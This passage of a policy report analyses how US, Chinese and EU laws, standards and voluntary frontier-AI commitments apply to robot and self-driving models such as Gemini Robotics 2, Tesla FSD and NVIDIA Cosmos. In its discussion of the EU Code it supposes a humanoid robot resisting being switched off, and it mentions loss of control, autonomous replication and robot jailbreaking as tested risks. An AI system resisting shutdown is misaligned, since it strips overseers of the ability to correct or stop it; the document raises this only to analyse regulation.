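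Moving regulation to the federal level on these terms would change little for robots. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, also defines a frontier model as a foundation model above 10^26 FLOP. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft closely follows the state laws, though it defines critical safety incidents somewhat differently and allows penalties of up to $1 million a day. The larger effect might be on future state laws. If the June draft became law, a state that wanted a lower threshold for robot models, like the one Executive Order 14110 set for biology, might have to wait three years to set one.

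Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention robots or vehicles. A federal strategy to promote robotics wouldn't by itself bring robot models under the order, because only the NSA director can designate a covered model. Tesla and other carmakers remain subject to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, even if these definitions change.

### The five test models

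The verdicts for Executive Order 14110 use its interim compute threshold and show what would have happened if the order were still in force.

| Test model | Order 14110 (revoked) | Order 14409 and its framework | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Only if its Gemini base exceeds 10^26 | Possible for the planning model, very unlikely for the action models | Planning model covered if above 10^26; action models open to interpretation |
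| OpenVLA | No | No | No |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving 15 | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | No | Very unlikely | No |
| Cosmos 3 Super | No | Outside the framework because it is open | No |

Most of the conclusions under state law rest on compute alone, so they don't depend on how a court reads "generality of output". Tesla's network would be below the threshold even if it had used a hundred times as much compute as the rough estimate. Alpamayo writes text, but nothing suggests that it can hack. The order itself has no exception for open models, so the NSA could in theory designate Cosmos 3 Super, but the model would need much stronger hacking skills than anyone has reported.

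Gemini Robotics is the only real candidate for a frontier model. Whether its planning model qualifies depends on how much compute was used to train Gemini 3.5 Flash. That figure is unpublished and could be above or below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If it is above, the planning model is probably a substantially modified frontier model, and Google has to publish a report on it. A model card is enough if it contains the required information, and Google already publishes one.

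Google could argue that the action models no longer have generality of output. It could more easily argue that the on-robot version isn't covered, because its Gemma base is probably far too small to have needed 10^26 FLOP of training. If the larger action model counts as a frontier model, Google must assess its catastrophic risks, and a company that only buys the model for its robots has no duties under either state law.

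## How Chinese rules divide chatbots, cars and robots

China has no binding rule specifically for the most capable AI models. Its rules depend mainly on what a company offers and to whom, so a public chatbot, a car and a humanoid robot come under different rules even if the same model runs all three. A company that offers a public chatbot built on a small model can have more legal duties than a laboratory that keeps a very large model for internal use.

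Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still had no dedicated national AI law, though the government planned to speed up work on one. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes stricter enforcement in 2026 to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

### Rules for generated content

China's main rules for chatbots are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to services that generate "text, images, audio, video, or other content" for the public in mainland China. They don't cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

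A company could therefore train the world's most capable model, use it only for its own research and have no duties under the Measures. In California, a large frontier developer would have to assess the catastrophic risks of using such a model internally. The exclusion also covers XPENG's world model, X-World, as long as the company uses it only to develop its own cars. In the EU, a general-purpose model used this way could fall under the AI Act.

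A provider that serves the public is responsible for the content its service generates as if it had produced that content itself. It must use lawfully sourced training data and base models. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can require it to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures don't define that phrase, but it would presumably cover a chatbot that discusses the news.

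Frontier oversight also uses assessment, reporting and government access, but here they mainly serve to control content. The Measures prohibit subversive, extremist, obscene and false material, among other things. Instructions for a weapon could count as content that endangers national security, but the provider doesn't have to test whether its model could supply them. A more detailed standard for these services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025, but it is a recommended standard and isn't binding by itself.

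Two older sets of rules also apply to online services. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms cover services that use algorithms to personalise, rank or filter information, or to dispatch workers and vehicles. The 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis" cover generated and edited media, including virtual scenes, and require labels on material that could mislead people. A robotaxi company might therefore have to file the algorithm that assigns cars to passengers, but not the neural network that drives the cars.

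### The voice assistant and the driving network

The Interim Measures very likely cover a car's voice assistant if it uses generative AI, because it generates speech for the public and the Measures have no exception for services inside a product. A carmaker that buys the model from someone else can still be a provider, because the definition covers anyone who uses the technology to provide the service. Whether the carmaker must also carry out the security assessment depends on what the assistant does. An assistant that summarises the news is closer to having "public opinion properties" than one that only adjusts the temperature.

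The Measures very probably don't cover the driving network. They treat providers as producers of online information, and steering and braking aren't information in that sense. Duties such as checking output for false or obscene material would also make little sense for a driving network, though a lawyer could argue that steering and braking are "other content".

Some outputs of a driving system are harder to classify. Tesla's car generates a video of the street for the driver's screen, which fits the wording of Article 2 better than anything its driving network does. NVIDIA's Alpamayo generates a short text explanation before it chooses a path. Nobody receives a text service while that explanation stays inside the car, but a carmaker that displayed it on the dashboard might be providing one. The rules would then apply to the explanation, but they wouldn't require anyone to test the driving.

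Humanoid robots make this limit more important. In the EU, speech can make a robot's network general-purpose, and the resulting duties apply to the whole model. In China, speech makes the robot's maker a provider of generated content, but the resulting duties concern what the robot says, so the maker could meet all of them without anyone checking what the robot's arms do.

### Frontier dangers appear mostly in guidance

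Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't define a class of frontier models or give their developers specific duties, so it is mainly a basis for later rules.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes much closer to the concerns behind frontier oversight, but it isn't binding. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, produced it. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, classifies risks more finely and gives principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, including the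 misuse of open models and loss of control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) warns in its preface that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, that risks are spreading from cyberspace to the physical world, and that AI able to improve itself might develop beyond human control. The dangers of automated cyberattacks and loss of human control closely match those that shaped frontier oversight elsewhere.

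The new version also gives embodied AI more attention. In the television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), the interviewer pointed out that the new version lists the risks of embodied AI and of AI agents separately. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, replied that this reflects a structural shift in governance, because what an agent does in virtual space can now have consequences in the physical world. The new version still covers agents in more detail. It has an appendix of about nine pages on managing their risks, but none for embodied AI.

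Wen described the framework as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, even though it isn't mandatory. A robot maker that ignored it might therefore have trouble with a regulator later, but it would have broken a rule only if a binding law required the same thing.

### Cars have binding standards

The label on a Chinese vehicle standard shows its legal force. A plain "GB" standard is mandatory, and nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails it. "GB/T" standards are recommended, and "GB/Z" documents only offer guidance. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, explains these categories and lists the main rules for automated vehicles. Its author compiled it with the help of language models and checked it with experts in China.

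China began tightening its rules for driver assistance before it had a mandatory standard. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on vehicle approval, recalls and software updates. It requires carmakers to file updates with the authorities before sending them to cars. In April, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the ministry called carmakers to a meeting and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating what it could do.

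A mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that work within a single lane, handle several lanes or follow a navigation route, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* describes an evaluation that combines track tests, road trials and a review of the manufacturer's documents. The standard also includes requirements for recording data, communicating with the driver and training users.

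The standard will apply to most of the market. According to Gasgoo, 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have systems of this kind. More than 30 per cent can follow a navigation route.

Cars at Levels 3 and 4 will have their own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, from 1 July 2027. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. The manufacturer must keep a file of safety evidence, which assessors review before confirming the results with tests. TechNode reports that the standard also covers remote assistance, which matters for driverless robotaxis.

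Until then, Level 3 cars depend on a pilot programme. The industry ministry approved the first two models, Changan's Deepal SL03 and the Arcfox Alpha S, on 15 December 2025. Cities run their own schemes for driverless services, often with demanding entry conditions. In Jiangmen, for example, a company must complete 200,000 kilometres of road testing and 100,000 kilometres of demonstration service before it can charge for rides with nobody in the driver's seat.

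None of these standards has a compute threshold. XPENG's VLA 2.0 will have to pass the Level 2 standard in a supervised car and the stricter one in a Level 4 robotaxi, whether the company trained it with 10^23 FLOP or a thousand times as much. The same would apply to Tesla's network if Tesla sold version 15 in China. The EU has no deadline for adding comparable AI requirements to its vehicle law.

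However, these tests are done on the car, so they show only indirectly what the network has learned. In November 2026 a national standards committee published six drafts that come closer to overseeing the model itself. They cover how to develop end-to-end driving models, how to test systems built on them and how to assess the risks of AI in vehicles. All six are GB/Z documents, so even the final versions will only be guidance.

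The difference between testing a car and testing its network matters when the software is updated. Under Shanghai's rules for road tests, a company needs official approval for a material change to its software. It can use a simpler procedure for some lesser changes, including an update that doesn't substantially alter the software's architecture, add automated functions or change the conditions the system can drive in. Retraining the network from scratch on new data could plausibly qualify for the simpler procedure, even though the car might behave very differently afterwards.

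Enforcement is becoming broader. In August 2026 four government agencies began a one-year campaign to check, among other things, whether carmakers have properly tested their driving functions, advertise them accurately, and keep the logs that investigators need. The industry ministry is also overseeing work on a mandatory standard for sending data about safety events to a national platform, which would cover both driver assistance and automated driving. This would be similar to incident reporting in the oversight of frontier AI.

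A revised Road Traffic Safety Law would go further. Under the draft published in August, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations that occurred while automated driving was switched on, unless it proved that the system had nothing to do with them. Government departments would organise risk assessments of automated driving and could suspend systems they considered dangerous. The draft has had only its first reading and is not yet binding.

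### Robots mostly have a plan for standards

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. On 28 February 2026 a committee under the industry ministry released a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, which more than 120 organisations had helped to develop, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) lists its six parts:

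- basic common standards
- brain-like and intelligent computing
- limbs and components
- complete machines and systems
- applications
- safety and ethics

The second part suggests that China may eventually have standards for robot models as well as robot bodies. But a standards system is a non-binding plan for which standards to write, and the standards themselves may not be binding either. Under Chinese law, standards that a ministry issues for its own industry are only recommended, so a standard will be compulsory for robot makers only if the national authorities adopt it as a plain GB.

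In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) adds that the system doesn't require regular reports on where robots are in use. Such reports would be useful because the industry is already large, with more than 140 humanoid manufacturers and over 330 models, according to ministry figures cited by China Daily (2026). A platform launched in Beijing in June could help, because it can give each humanoid an identity that stays with it from manufacture to recycling. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) presents the platform as a management service, not as a condition for selling a robot.

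Some robots are subject to binding local rules because they use the road. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, regulates driverless machines for delivery, mobile retail and security patrols. Operators need insurance, a safety officer who can take control and a record of testing before they can run a pilot. The rules define these machines as low-speed electric vehicles with wheels, so they would not cover a patrol robot that walked on legs, even if it followed the same route and used the same AI model as a wheeled one.

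A company whose humanoid injures someone may still have to pay compensation. In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that providers of generative software are liable only if they were at fault, but that the standard is stricter for embodied AI. Liability gives robot makers a reason to be careful, but it applies only after an injury and doesn't require them to test for any particular danger beforehand.

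### The five test models

The verdicts assume that a company offers each model, or a product containing it, to the public in mainland China.

| Test model | Rules for generated content | AI-specific rules for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Yes for the planning model's speech; no for the action models | Guidance and planned standards |
| OpenVLA | No | Guidance and planned standards |
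| Tesla Full Self-Driving 15 | No for the driving network; arguable for the screen video | Mandatory Level 2 standard from January 2027 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Probably not, unless the car displays its reasoning | Mandatory standard for the car's automation level |
| Cosmos 3 Super | Yes, if a company runs it as a public service | None for the model itself |

The verdicts on Tesla and Alpamayo are fairly settled for driving, because both standards depend on what the car does. Tesla's row is based on the assumption that the company would sell its system as driver assistance. The other standard would apply at Level 3 or above.

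Whether the Interim Measures apply to Google's planning model depends on how the robot's maker uses it. In a home robot that talks to its owner, the maker would be providing generated speech to the public. In a closed warehouse, where the model only gives instructions to the action model, the Measures probably wouldn't apply. This difference in use wouldn't matter for a language model whose duties are based on compute, such as Gemini under EU rules.

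Cosmos 3 Super generates text and video, both of which are types of content the Measures cover. A company that put the model on a public website for making videos would be a provider, but a carmaker that used it privately to generate training data would not. The Measures don't address whether publishing a model's weights counts as offering a service, so it's unclear whether NVIDIA would be a provider if it only made the model available for download.

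### A different gap from the one thresholds leave

For ordinary road accidents, China's approach leaves a smaller gap than a compute threshold would. A driving network can be dangerous at any size, even far below such a threshold. China's mandatory standards apply to the car, so a carmaker can't escape them by training a smaller network or by arguing that driving is a single task.

The approach is weaker against dangers that come from a model's general knowledge. Suppose a humanoid's planning model knows enough about software to break into a network. The content rules apply to the robot's speech, and a future robot standard might limit the force of its arms, but neither necessarily leads anyone to test whether it can hack. TC260 has recognised dangers of this kind in its framework, but Chinese officials haven't yet turned that part of the guidance into duties for developers. Some companies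 have made voluntary commitments.

Product rules can also miss a fault that several products share. If XPENG used one base model for its cars, humanoids and voice assistants, different authorities could examine each product under different rules without having to examine the base model. A law on frontier models would require the base model's developer to look for the fault once, before it reached all three products, but only if the model met the law's definition.

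New products create another gap, because regulators have to write rules for each one. A law based on compute, by contrast, applies to a large enough general model as soon as someone puts it in a robot. China's industry ministry began work in 2024 on the Level 2 standard, which takes effect in 2027, when most new cars will already have the technology. At the same pace, a mandatory standard for humanoids begun in 2026 would take effect in about 2029, two years after XPENG's humanoid is due to start work.

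## What companies have promised voluntarily

The main voluntary commitments mostly don't cover the robot and driving models that the legal definitions miss, even though companies can promise more than the law requires. These commitments apply to general-purpose models at the frontier, much as the laws do, and the best-known companies that specialise in robots or self-driving cars haven't signed them. Google has signed them and also makes robot models. It publishes safety tests for its robots, but these cover different dangers from its frontier tests.

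### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many different tasks and are at least as capable as today's leading models. The text doesn't mention robots or cars. A network that can only drive is outside the definition because it isn't general-purpose. A household robot raises the same question as it does under the EU's AI Act, which is whether different chores count as different tasks.

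Unlike the AI Act's rules for models, the Seoul definition includes systems, so a whole robot could in principle count as frontier AI. Signatories also promised to consider the context in which they deploy a model, so if Google puts a frontier model in a humanoid robot, the company's risk assessment should take the robot into account.

The definition has no compute threshold and depends on comparison with other models, which makes NVIDIA's world model, Cosmos 3 Super, difficult to classify. It scored far above Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about driving, but nothing suggests that it is among the most capable models overall. It would count as frontier AI if leading in one field were enough. The more natural reading is that a model has to compete across many fields, since the same sentence of the definition requires it to be general-purpose.

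Under the White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the best model the same company had already produced. A robot version of Gemini would rarely qualify, because it is unlikely to be more powerful overall than the Gemini model it came from. A robot start-up would have met the condition more easily if it had signed, because its new model would have had to be more powerful only than its own previous best. It could still have argued that a model that outputs movements isn't generative.

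### Who signed

NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. That brought the total to 20. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, gave the same number that December.

None of the 20 companies is mainly a robot or self-driving company, but several have such businesses. Besides Google and NVIDIA, they include Amazon, which owns the robotaxi company Zoox, and Samsung, the largest shareholder in the robot maker Rainbow Robotics.

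Some promises cover the company that signed but not its sister companies. Google signed, but the robotaxi company Waymo is a separate subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. xAI signed and Tesla didn't, although Elon Musk runs both. xAI's promises can cover its language model Grok, which Tesla offers as a voice assistant in its cars, but they don't cover the neural network that drives those cars.

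Signing also hasn't always led to a published framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one and six that haven't, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). IBM has only summarised its existing practices. Samsung has published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on the product itself. Such a framework could presumably apply to a home robot, but METR doesn't count Samsung's among the frontier policies.

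In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. These included testing models for weaknesses before release. The best-known signatories develop language models, so the commitments are closer to the Seoul ones than to China's rules for cars.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is now shorter. It includes 21 companies that signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

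| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | Frontier safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Published |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Published |
| NVIDIA, Meta | Signed | Not signed | Published |
| Samsung | Signed | Not signed | On-device framework only |
| Tesla, XPENG, Waymo, Wayve, Figure AI, Physical Intelligence | Not signed | Not signed | None on METR's list |

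Tesla and XPENG have not signed the Code, but this isn't evidence that they are avoiding anything. A company whose driving network isn't general-purpose has no duties under this part of the Act, so it doesn't need the Code to show compliance. NVIDIA's absence matters more because Cosmos 3 Super is general-purpose and may be above the threshold for systemic risk. If it is, NVIDIA has the same legal duties as a signatory and must show in another way that it meets them.

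The safety chapter is the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. Its chairs wrote it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have models advanced enough to need it, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
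- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Physical action isn't one of the four. It appears in an appendix on the sources of risk, where "capabilities to control physical systems" comes last in a list of 14 model capabilities. A separate list of circumstances that can make a model more dangerous includes access to physical systems. A signatory should therefore consider whether a robot's body might make a systemic risk worse, but doesn't have to treat injury by a robot as a systemic risk in its own right.

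Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the chapter gives major accidents as an example. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A robot dropping a box on someone's foot meets none of these conditions. A flaw that let attackers take over a planning model in 50,000 humanoids might meet all three, particularly if only a very capable model could plan the attack. The same flaw in a small action model would be just as dangerous to people nearby, but harder to classify as a risk of advanced capabilities.

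Loss of control could also apply to robots. The chapter defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and makes no exception for models that run machines. A humanoid robot that resisted being switched off would fit this definition well, but one that tripped over a cable would not.

Signatories must report more than incidents involving the four listed risks. If a model's involvement directly or indirectly leads to a death, the signatory must tell the AI Office within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. For serious harm to someone's health, the limit is 15 days. A fatal robot accident could therefore be reportable even if the company had never identified such accidents as a systemic risk. The requirement applies only to models with systemic risk, so it wouldn't cover a death caused by a robot running on OpenVLA.

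The chapter covers models, not systems, but signatories have to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including the tools it will have in products they plan to build. If Google plans to use a Gemini model as a robot's planner, it would have to test the model with access to real or simulated robot controls, not just in a chat window, at least where those controls affect the risk in question.

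### What frontier safety policies look for

The twelve published policies give more detail on which dangers each company tests for. METR found in 2024 that every policy it studied set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, assisting cyberattacks, replicating autonomously and automating AI research. METR later compared the policies of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Meta and xAI.

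A developer can test for all of these dangers without a robot. A policy built around them would apply to a robot's planning model if that model contained enough knowledge about pathogens or software, whether or not it could move an arm. It is more accurate to say that such a policy doesn't address robots than that it excludes them. If a company explicitly excluded robots, the public would at least know that it had considered them and decided to deal with them elsewhere.

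Google DeepMind's policy is the most relevant here because the company also makes robot models. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, aims to address severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models", a phrase that doesn't mention robots. The framework is built around *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections.

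The new version added another set of levels for Google to track in some areas and merged the categories for misalignment and AI research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside analysis, considers it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Google therefore largely decides for itself whether a robot version of Gemini needs new frontier tests or can rely on those for the original.

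### Gemini Robotics: which tests Google reports

Google publishes reports on the frontier tests of some Gemini models. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* examines how far that language model, as part of a larger system, could reduce the cost of high-impact cyberattacks. The model cards for the planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and for the on-robot action model don't report any such tests.

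For the planning model, the card instead refers readers to the card for its base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for details such as training data and known limitations. The closest public evidence about the planner's frontier risks is therefore whatever Google has published about Flash. Google DeepMind tested the planner itself for harmful content and found that it complied with Gemini's safety policies about as well as Flash. This suggests that the text safeguards still work after the extra training, but it doesn't show that they work when the model is directing a robot.

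The EU Code has a test that helps to judge whether this inheritance is reasonable. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than another, and rely on the other's assessment, if the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, the model doesn't score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, and no other known differences materially increase the risk. For bioweapons, the planner probably passes, because Google trained it further on space, time and physical tasks, which should add little knowledge of pathogens. The test is harder to apply to loss of control, because a model that directs a humanoid has ways to obstruct people that a chatbot doesn't.

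Google's tests for robots cover quite different dangers. The best known is ASIMOV, a benchmark for physical safety. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, describes the three parts of ASIMOV's second version. One tests whether a model can identify how a described or pictured situation could injure someone, another whether it stays within a particular robot's limits, and the last whether it can detect a danger developing in a video.

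In a typical question about limits, the model is told that its robot can carry 10 kilograms in each arm, must use both arms for anything heavier and can't lift more than 20 kilograms. It then has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may pick up. In the autumn of 2025, the major models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, each broke such rules at least 30 per cent of the time when they had to combine the robot's limits, physics and what they could see. Those three models have since been superseded, but the result shows that a model can be at the frontier in other respects and still be bad at keeping within a robot's physical limits.

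With Gemini Robotics 2, Google introduced a test called ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises tasks that the robot can't do and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner beat its predecessor and other frontier models in separate tests of following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They add that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

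These results are encouraging, but they are mostly comparisons. Coming first doesn't show that a model is safe enough to work beside people, especially on a kind of test that the leading models of 2025 often failed. *ARC* also objects that ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves but doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what the robot is allowed to do at a particular site. *ARC* proposes its own scheme for this, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the point is sound, because a robot's brakes can fail even when its planner correctly orders a stop.

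Timing is another limit. Hansen and Xu report that the planner can find important moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot hand moving at half a metre a second would travel 48 centimetres in that time. That precision may be good enough for moving on to the next step of a task, but not for avoiding a collision. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone.

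The on-robot model has the least public evidence. Google DeepMind says it tracked collision rates, quality of motion and performance in unfamiliar situations, but the model card gives no results for any of them. The card does report how often the robot completed its tasks. On one two-armed robot, for example, success rose from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent as the model received more training examples.

Google evaluated the model mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place, and the new model card excludes the risks of moving around or controlling a whole body. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, which covers the first version, listed new jailbreaking techniques for robots as a risk. The new card mentions red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but not jailbreaking.

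Google also bars customers from using the planner in healthcare, transport or any other setting where a fault could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. Read literally, this would rule out most work by humanoid robots near people, since a heavy robot can injure someone by falling over. Yet Parada presents the technology as a step towards robots that are useful in homes and workplaces. The restriction may help Google if a customer causes an accident, but it is no substitute for evidence that the model is safe in those settings.

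### What driving and robot companies publish instead

Driving companies tend to publish results from the road. Waymo compares its driverless cars' crashes per million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Tesla publishes how far its cars travel between collisions with Full Self-Driving switched on. A person supervises the system in most of those cars, so these figures measure the car and driver together and are weaker evidence about the network alone. Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement in version 15 is even weaker evidence without the starting rate.

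Good road data is better evidence about ordinary accidents than any benchmark, because it measures the harm itself. Google has no comparable data for Gemini Robotics, which isn't yet in wide use. But crash rates are weak evidence about rare or deliberate harm. A fleet with an excellent record could still be vulnerable to an attack on every car at once.

Figure AI and Physical Intelligence can't yet offer evidence on Waymo's scale, because far fewer robots than cars operate around the public. Tests before release therefore matter more for robot makers than for an established robotaxi company. Neither company is on METR's list, nor is the driving company Wayve. Their absence is understandable if their models contain no useful information about weapons or hacking, but models built on large language models may retain some.

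### The five test models

The table shows which promises apply to each model. A "no" under the EU Code doesn't remove any legal duty.

| Test model | Seoul commitments | EU Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Yes for the planning model if it counts as frontier AI; action models open to interpretation | Yes, if its Gemini base has systemic risk |
| OpenVLA | No | No |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving 15 | No, Tesla hasn't signed | No |
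| Alpamayo 1.5 | Very unlikely, though NVIDIA has signed | No, NVIDIA hasn't signed |
| Cosmos 3 Super | Probably not, unless leading in one field is enough | No, NVIDIA hasn't signed |

The definition makes little difference for Tesla, which has made neither set of promises. Tesla would have to sign and also build a more general model before either set applied. NVIDIA has already signed the Seoul commitments, so they could cover a more capable successor to Cosmos 3 without any new promise from the company. However, NVIDIA itself would largely decide when a model was covered.

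## What vehicle and robot safety rules cover instead

A company whose robot or car falls outside frontier oversight can argue that other laws already regulate its product more strictly. This is true of crash safety for driverless cars in the EU, where an authority must approve a car before anyone can sell it, while frontier rules mostly leave the assessment to the developer. The argument is weaker in the United States, where the government does most of its checking once cars are on the road, and weaker still for humanoid robots, which don't yet have a finished safety standard of their own. None of these rules requires anyone to check whether the model inside could attack a computer network.

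### What a driverless car has to prove in the EU

The EU's main rules for driverless vehicles are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. They apply to vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and to cars that park themselves. A private car that could drive itself anywhere doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

The manufacturer has to show that the driving system poses no more risk to passengers and other road users than a human driver would in similar situations. This applies to the system's driving overall and to each type of safety-relevant scenario. A robotaxi that had fewer crashes than human drivers in total but hit more cyclists would therefore not meet the requirement.

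Road testing alone can't prove this for the worst crashes, because they are rare. About 1.2 people die in the United States for every 100 million miles of driving. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, its operator can be 95 per cent confident that the true death rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that its cars were no deadlier than ordinary traffic, the operator would need:

3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) = 250 million miles without a death

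A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take more than three years to drive that far.

Manufacturers must therefore submit a reasoned case for safety as well as test results. They analyse what could go wrong, including sensor failures, bad weather, lost connections, foreseeable misuse by passengers, tampering and cyberattack, and explain how the design deals with each. They also need a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and fixing dangers throughout the product's life. The approval authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that is valid for at most three years.

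The authority, or a technical service working for it, spot-checks the argument and then runs or witnesses tests. On a track, the car must cope with a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, vehicles cutting in and a vehicle ahead braking hard. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, which makes it harder to tune a car to a known test. Testers also simulate faults in individual parts. On public roads, they check how the car handles junctions, traffic lights and roadworks.

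Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but not as the only evidence. They have to show how closely the simulation matches physical tests, where it stops being reliable and how uncertain its results are. If the simulation involves chance, they must be able to repeat a run exactly. If a carmaker used a world model such as Cosmos 3 or XPENG's X-World to support an application for approval, these requirements could apply to the model even though it isn't in any car. They wouldn't apply if the carmaker used the model only to make training video.

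In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) extended the rules further up the supply chain by making the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that every organisation involved in developing the driving system meets most of the safety management requirements. A carmaker that built its system on NVIDIA's Alpamayo would presumably need an arrangement with NVIDIA to ensure this. The arrangement would cover how NVIDIA manages the safety of the driving system, but not the model's other capabilities.

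These strict rules have so far applied to small numbers of vehicles. The EU's scheme for driverless vehicles lets companies skip some ordinary approval requirements if they register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. The Commission has started to lift the limit, first for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h.

### After a software update

The EU applies two UN regulations to the software in these cars, Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on updates. Before sending out an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. Otherwise it can send the update without asking the authority.

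Each approved version of the driving software has an identification number, and the car records which version was running whenever it brakes in an emergency or collides with something. Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer has to change the number if a new version alters the software's function in a way relevant to the approval. Retraining a driving network would seem to count as such a change, though a carmaker could argue that the function is still driving.

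Regulators are still debating how to handle this. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Authorities would examine how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, and would not need to re-approve each model update. This would suit networks that developers retrain every few weeks, but an authority might never test the version that customers are using.

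### Driver assistance and the new UN rules

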